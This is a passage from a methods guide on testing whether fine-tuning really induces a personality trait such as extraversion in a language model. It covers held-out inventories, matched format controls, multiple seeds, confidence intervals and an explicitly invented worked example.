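An instrument can look quite different from an inventory and still contain much of the same information. TRAIT's developers trained a classifier only on TRAIT scenarios and tested it on the items of the IPIP-NEO-300. It identified the right trait for 64% of the items, compared with 20% for guessing, and correctly classified 93% as describing a high or low level of the trait. Since training on scenarios helped a model recognise questionnaire items, training on questionnaire items may also help it recognise the "high" options in scenarios. TRAIT is a particularly weak held-out test for a model trained on the BFI, because its scenarios were developed from BFI items.

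Suppose a developer uses a generator model to write training dialogues from the description "warm, gregarious, assertive and full of positive emotion", then gives a judge model the same description to rate the fine-tuned model's text. The judge will reward whatever the generator produced in response to those words, including stock phrases such as "I love meeting new people!", so the score measures how closely the fine-tuned model imitates the generator.

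One way to detect this is to paste such phrases into 100 replies from the untrained model. If the judge rates the altered replies about as highly as the fine-tuned model's, it is reacting to the phrases. Hiding which model wrote each text also helps, as does having the judge rate all five traits without knowing the target, and writing its instructions separately from the training prompts. Human raters are a useful check on the judge, though stock phrases can mislead them too. Song and colleagues avoided judges because they consider labelling open-ended replies highly prone to error.

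Scenario questions can measure something other than the trait they are meant to test. In one TRAIT question about extraversion, a user goes for walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends has made the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The extraverted options are to keep the walks social or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. A very outgoing assistant that listened to the user would recommend walking alone, and TRAIT would score that answer as introverted. Aligned models averaged 32.8 for extraversion on TRAIT, while models with only pretraining averaged 46.9. Part of that difference could come from aligned models paying more attention to what the user wants.

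The professionals' 97.5% agreement shows that people can tell which option an extravert would prefer for themselves. It doesn't settle this question, because the model is giving advice to someone else. A better item for a fine-tuned assistant would leave the user's preference open, for example by asking for ideas for a free Saturday.

A study with too few scenarios can miss a real change. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of extraverted choices from 35% to 40%. With 50 scenarios in each measurement, the standard error of the difference is nearly 10 percentage points, so the study will probably fail to detect the increase. With 1,000 scenarios, the standard error is about 2 points, and the increase becomes detectable. Using the same scenarios before and after training should reduce the error further.

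The reply-based test has a different limitation, which is that a model could become moderately more extraverted without its score changing much. A correlation of 0.30 between a person's trait score and their rating of a reply means the trait explains only about 9% of the variation in those ratings, so many tagged replies are weak measures of the trait. The test is hard to game because models could hardly identify which trait a reply was meant to measure, with an average F1 of 0.09, compared with 0.83 for BFI-44 items. Song and colleagues acknowledge that preferences among fixed replies don't capture how traits appear in freely written text.

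Before treating a null result as evidence against the trait, a researcher should check that the instrument responds when the trait is clearly present. An easy way is to test the model before fine-tuning with a strong instruction to be extraverted. TRAIT passes this check for extraversion in GPT-4, which scored 35 without an instruction, 96 when told to be high in the trait and 3 when told to be low. If a similar model still scored 35 after fine-tuning, the instrument's insensitivity would be unlikely to explain the result.

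The check has to cover the trait and model being studied. When instructed to be high in psychopathy, GPT-4 scored 37, 80 or nearly 100 on that trait, depending on the prompt template. A study of dark traits that used the least effective template could find almost no change in a model that would change greatly under a different one.

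## What study design would support the claim that a trait was induced?

Almost any fine-tuning changes how a model answers, so a model trained on extraverted content may score higher on a held-out instrument for reasons unrelated to the trait. To show that the content caused the rise, a researcher needs to compare the model with others that had similar training without that content.

Suppose a developer wants to make an open 8-billion-parameter model more extraverted. The training set mixes sociable dialogues with answered items from one inventory, as in FATE-5. The developer hopes to show that the model became more extraverted and didn't just learn the inventory's answers.

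### Fixing the claim and the instruments

Before training, the developer writes down the claim, such as "Compared with the same training on neutral content, this training raises the share of extraverted choices in everyday scenarios by at least five percentage points." This fixes the outcome, the comparison and the smallest change that counts.

The model's starting score on the trait needs to leave room for change in the intended direction. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) notes that models score high on agreeableness before steering, which limits how much their scores can rise. Extraversion is usually a better choice because many models score near the middle before fine-tuning.

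The test battery consists of the inventory used in training, a held-out inventory and a set of scenarios. If the claim covers conversation, the developer adds rated free text. Both inventories need positively and negatively keyed items for all five traits. Every model takes the whole battery with the same prompt and no trait label. The developer also reports how many answers were unusable for each model. Rajput and colleagues, for example, dropped about 6 to 10% of responses for not following the required format.

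The developer also fixes the questions before any model answers them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* when studying how training changes a model's response to persona prompts, such as "You accept moderate risk." They estimated the pattern of changes from 181 questions and tested it on 45 new ones, which they fixed before running the models. However, they wrote those 45 after seeing a first result on the original questions, which could have influenced the wording. A separate model-based writer with no access to any results produced another 45. In OLMo-3, the model with the strongest evidence, the pattern predicted answers on both sets.

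Writing questions without seeing results prevents a researcher from favouring those likely to give the desired result, but the questions may still measure the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues didn't pretest their questions with people, and both new sets used the same three kinds of task as the original set.

For their later analyses of saved outputs, they fixed the decision rules first and recorded a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. One rule required a significant benefit in at least 22 of 42 transfers between models to call a pattern broadly reusable. They found such a benefit in at most one, so the rule made it hard to present the result as a success.

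### Splitting the content and training the models

The developer trains the model on content from three of the six extraversion facets and builds the held-out inventory from the other three. New items on the trained facets are also useful if the developer reports their results separately.

Some facets may be easier to shift than others, and if the trained facets happened to be the easy ones, the result would look like leakage. Swapping the trained and untrained facets in half of the runs removes this problem. An overlap audit then compares the training data with every instrument, including the scenarios.

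A developer who claims that the training data or method induces extraversion needs several training runs per condition, each with a different seed. Five per condition would be a reasonable start. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models even on the same data. The developer keeps the final checkpoint of every run, so that nobody can choose the one with the best score. A company that only wants to describe the model it is about to release can test that model alone.

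### What each comparison model rules out

| Comparison model | Its training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | The score was already high, or the test prompt raised it |
| Format control | Same amount and layout of data, with neutral content or shuffled answers | Practice with the format, or fine-tuning in general, raised the score |
| Other-trait model | The same kind of data, written for conscientiousness | Any personality training raises extraversion |
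| Item-only model | Only the answered items from the trained inventory | Learning the answers is enough to produce the result |

The format control needs the same training settings as the trait fine-tuning and the same number of examples, of similar length. For the dialogues, the developer can keep the situations but use replies written by the untuned model. For the questionnaire part, one good option is to replace the items with neutral statements, such as "You prefer tea to coffee", and keep the same proportion of each answer. This shows the effect of practice with the rating scale.

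The other option is to keep the personality items but shuffle their answers, which also controls for exposure to the items. The shuffling has to break the link between the answers and the trait. Rajput and colleagues trained on random answers whose averages still matched the target profile, so the link remained, and they describe no neutral or fully shuffled control. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by training their control on the model's original ratings.

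The model trained on another trait shows whether the effect is specific to the target trait. If training for conscientiousness raises extraversion as much as training for extraversion does, the model may just be describing itself more favourably. Training on narcissism items had a similarly broad effect in the dark-triad models.

The item-only model shows how leakage affects scores on every instrument. It may still have the trait, because training on items alone can also change behaviour, as it did in the dark-triad models. Even so, if the main model does no better than the item-only model on the scenarios, the dialogues added nothing that the study could measure, whether or not the trait is real.

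### Why the control has to match

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* shows how misleading a comparison with only the untuned model can be. The study fine-tuned models on insecure code and trained matched controls on secure code with the same settings. In one experiment, three versions of GPT-4o answered the BFI-44 as 100 different personas, ten times per item:

| Measure on the BFI-44 | After insecure code | After secure code |
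|---|---|---|
| Robustness, change from the original model | −77% | −57% |
| Differences between personas, change from the original model | +88% | +1% |
| Answers of 1 or 5 (29.8% originally) | 60.4% | 27.1% |

Robustness here is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers to the same item under the same persona. The insecure content explains only part of the 77% fall in robustness, because training on secure code, the control, also lowered it. These falls mean that the average standard deviation became about 2.3 times as large after secure code and 4.3 times as large after insecure code, so the insecure content accounts for a further factor of about 1.9.

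By contrast, extreme answers fell slightly in the secure-code control, so fine-tuning in general can't explain why they doubled after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Every comparison model has to take every instrument, because a control result from one questionnaire may not apply to another. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the same three versions of GPT-4o gave extreme answers 19% of the time originally, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The secure-code control therefore showed more than half of the rise, although it showed no such rise on the BFI.

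The study also checked whether the models could still follow simple instructions. In one task, a table matched letters with digits and the model had to return the digit for a given letter. All three versions of GPT-4o were correct 300 times out of 300, so an inability to produce the requested digit can't explain their questionnaire answers. A personality study could add this check with little extra work.

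Controls can also show that a model is unsuitable for the experiment. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most open-ended prompts with code after training on either secure or insecure code. Its coherence score fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after secure code and to 7.4 after insecure code. The researchers excluded it from the main analysis because the secure control was affected almost as strongly as the insecure-code model. The exclusion seems reasonable, but they kept Qwen3-235B even though its coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after secure code, slightly lower than the 51.2 after insecure code. An exclusion rule written in advance, such as a minimum coherence score for the control, would settle such cases more convincingly.

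The study compared one model per training condition in each of four model families. Its error bars reflect variation between personas and between repeated answers, but not between training runs. Robustness fell further after training on insecure code in all four families, so one unusual run is less likely to explain the result.

### Giving every model the same test practice

Research on ability tests suggests another way to deal with practice effects. Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of question on a test, without using the test's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 base models. Models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on a knowledge test and 19 points higher on a mathematics test than older models with the same amount of pretraining computation.

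The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for the knowledge test and 600,000 problems for the mathematics test. The gaps shrank to about half a point. To check the method, they first gave some older models task practice, which put them about 9 and 22 points ahead of the same models without it. Giving both groups the same further practice removed those leads.

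The answer format alone could produce a gap. On two other tests, newer models had no significant lead when researchers scored the probability of each answer's text, but a lead appeared when the same questions were multiple choice. Only the format had changed, so memorised questions are a poor explanation for the lead. A model trained on rating scales may have a similar advantage on a personality inventory.

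Equal training also made different tests rank models more similarly. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 tests. After every model was trained for each test, the average agreement between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order.

A personality study could give all its models the same short training in rating neutral statements, then run the battery. If the main model's lead on the held-out inventory disappeared, practice with the format probably caused that lead. None of these experiments involved personality, though. Unlike ability tests, personality inventories have no correct answers to practise, so the practice statements must not favour either end of a trait. Too much practice could also weaken the trait the developer is trying to measure.

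The choice of practice data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the source. As an alternative, they used reinforcement learning on the test's own questions, rewarding the model for agreeing with its most common answer. This would be a bad choice for a personality inventory because it exposes the model to the items and rewards it for repeating whatever answer it already favours.

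Their results show that equal practice does not always erase differences. It removed nearly all of the average 27-point lead that models fine-tuned for mathematics had over their base model, but models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Zhang and colleagues note that testing models without extra practice is still the way to find out how they perform as released. A personality study that uses this method should therefore report scores before and after the practice.

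### A worked example

Here are invented results for the developer's study, all on a scale from 1 to 5. For the scenarios, 1 means the model never chose the extraverted option and 5 means it always did, so a change of 0.1 equals 2.5 percentage points.

| | Trained inventory | Held-out inventory | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, change from untuned | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Format control, change from untuned | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
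| Net change | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The leakage gap is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 points. The format control rose 0.4 points on both inventories, so subtracting it leaves the gap unchanged at 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. If the effects add up, the 1.5-point rise on the trained inventory consists of 0.4 points from the format, 0.2 that carried over to the held-out inventory and 0.9 that appeared only on the trained one. The effects won't add up exactly if many answers are already at 5.

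The net gap can differ from the original gap of 0.9. If the control had risen by only 0.1 on the held-out inventory, the net gap would be 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, and format practice would explain a third of the original gap.

A version trained only on the dialogues would show how much of the gap is an ordinary difference between the two inventories. If it gained 0.4 points on the trained inventory and 0.2 on the held-out one, the ordinary difference would account for 0.2 points of the gap, leaving about 0.7 attributable to training on the questionnaire items.

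The results clearly support the claim that the model answers the trained items differently. They offer only tentative support for a broader change in how it describes itself, because the net rise on the held-out inventory is 0.2 points. The developer's own claim fails because extraverted choices rose by 2.5 percentage points, short of the target of five.

The instruments may differ in sensitivity even though they use the same scale. To compare their sensitivity, the developer can measure how far an explicit instruction to be extraverted moves the untuned model's score on each. If the instruction adds 1.8 points on the held-out inventory and 2.4 on the scenarios, the net effect of training was about 11% of the instruction's effect on the inventory and 4% on the scenarios.

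### An interval over items and seeds

The net change of 0.2 would be somewhat different with other items or training seeds, and its confidence interval should allow for both. The net change equals the main model's score minus the control's, because the untuned model's score cancels out. The developer still needs the untuned score to tell whether the main model's score rose or the control's fell.

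Suppose the held-out inventory has 24 extraversion items, and the net change varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error from the items is 0.5 / √24, or about 0.10. There are five runs of the main model and five of the control, and within each group the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each group then contributes a standard error of 0.15 / √5, or about 0.067. These combine as follows:

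√(0.10² + 0.067² + 0.067²) ≈ 0.14

The 95% interval is 0.2 ± 0.27, or roughly −0.07 to 0.47. It includes zero, so the study hasn't established a change on the held-out inventory. With 48 items and ten runs per condition, the same estimate would have an interval of about 0.01 to 0.39, which barely excludes zero. The leakage gap of 0.9 is much easier to establish. If the trained inventory also has 24 items with the same spread, and the gap varies by 0.15 between the five main runs, the interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 1.2.

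A bootstrap can also produce a 95% interval for the net change, without a formula. The computer draws a new set of items at random, with repeats allowed, then draws runs of the main model and the control in the same way. It recalculates the net change, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With only a few runs, the interval is too narrow because the bootstrap underestimates the variance between runs, by about a fifth when there are five.

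Leaving out one source of variation can change a study's conclusion. Zhou and colleagues tested whether estimating a separate effect for each persona attribute and task improved their predictions. When they resampled only the test questions, the improvement was significant in five of seven pairs of models. When they also resampled the questions used to estimate the effects and corrected for the seven comparisons, it was significant in two. For the Tülu pair, the interval widened from [0.74, 3.22] points to [−0.09, 3.41].

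Reporting every trait prevents the developer from choosing a favourable one afterwards, but it makes chance findings more likely. Five traits on three instruments give 15 comparisons. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 54%. The comparison named in the original claim is therefore the main test, and the others need to be corrected for multiple comparisons.

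### Result patterns and the claims they allow

In this table, "up" means the net change is positive and its interval excludes zero. "Flat" means the interval is narrow enough to rule out a change of the size the developer decided would matter.

| Trained inventory | Held-out inventory | Scenarios and free text | Other evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Both inventories rose before subtracting the format control | Training changed how the model fills in questionnaires |
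| Up | Flat | Flat | – | The model learned to answer these items differently |
| Up | Up | Flat | Other traits stable | The model describes itself as more extraverted |
| Up | Up | Up | Other traits rose as much | Training changed the model broadly, perhaps towards friendliness |
| Up | Up | Up | Other traits stable, but the item-only model did as well | Training induced more extraverted behaviour, but the dialogues may have added nothing |
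| Up | Up | Up | Other traits stable, and the item-only model did worse | Training induced more extraverted behaviour in the situations tested, beyond the effect of the items |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Other traits stable | Behaviour changed, and the inventories missed it |

If an interval is too wide to count as either "up" or "flat", that instrument supports no claim in either direction.

Published results often show higher inventory scores without a matching change elsewhere. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, SFT and DPO did well on a multiple-choice inventory but worse on open-ended answers to scenarios and on a measure of writing style. Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave models demographic personas. Questionnaire answers shifted as expected for those groups, but the probabilities of realistic replies shifted in no coherent direction and didn't follow human patterns.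 Neither study subtracts a format control in these comparisons, so their results match the table only approximately.

### A version for a small budget

A small study can use one trait and one open model, with three training runs on the trait data and three on the format control. Each of Rajput and colleagues' training runs took about 14 to 32 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, so six similar runs would take roughly 84 to 192 hours. Training an item-only model as well would add little time because its training set is a few dozen short examples.

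Testing takes few resources by comparison. It would be enough to use one held-out inventory, with items keyed in both directions for all five traits, and about 1,000 multiple-choice scenarios written independently of the trained inventory. The developer can leave out the other-trait model, the swapped facets and the rated free text. Without the other-trait model, the scores on the remaining four traits are the main check on whether the effect is specific to the target trait.

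The format control is worth keeping, but a model trained for low extraversion on the same situations can replace it. If the high version scores 4.1 on the held-out inventory and the low version scores 2.9, half of the difference is 0.6 points. Subtracting one score from the other removes any format effect common to both versions. Memorised answers still affect the difference, because each version learned its own. The difference also doesn't show which version moved, so the untuned model's score is still necessary.

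Three runs per condition give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary, so for that part of the error, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval should rise to about 2.8. A developer who can do only one run can still compare the resulting model with the untuned one on held-out instruments. A clear rise would support a claim about that model, but it wouldn't show that the extraverted content caused the change or that the same training would work again.
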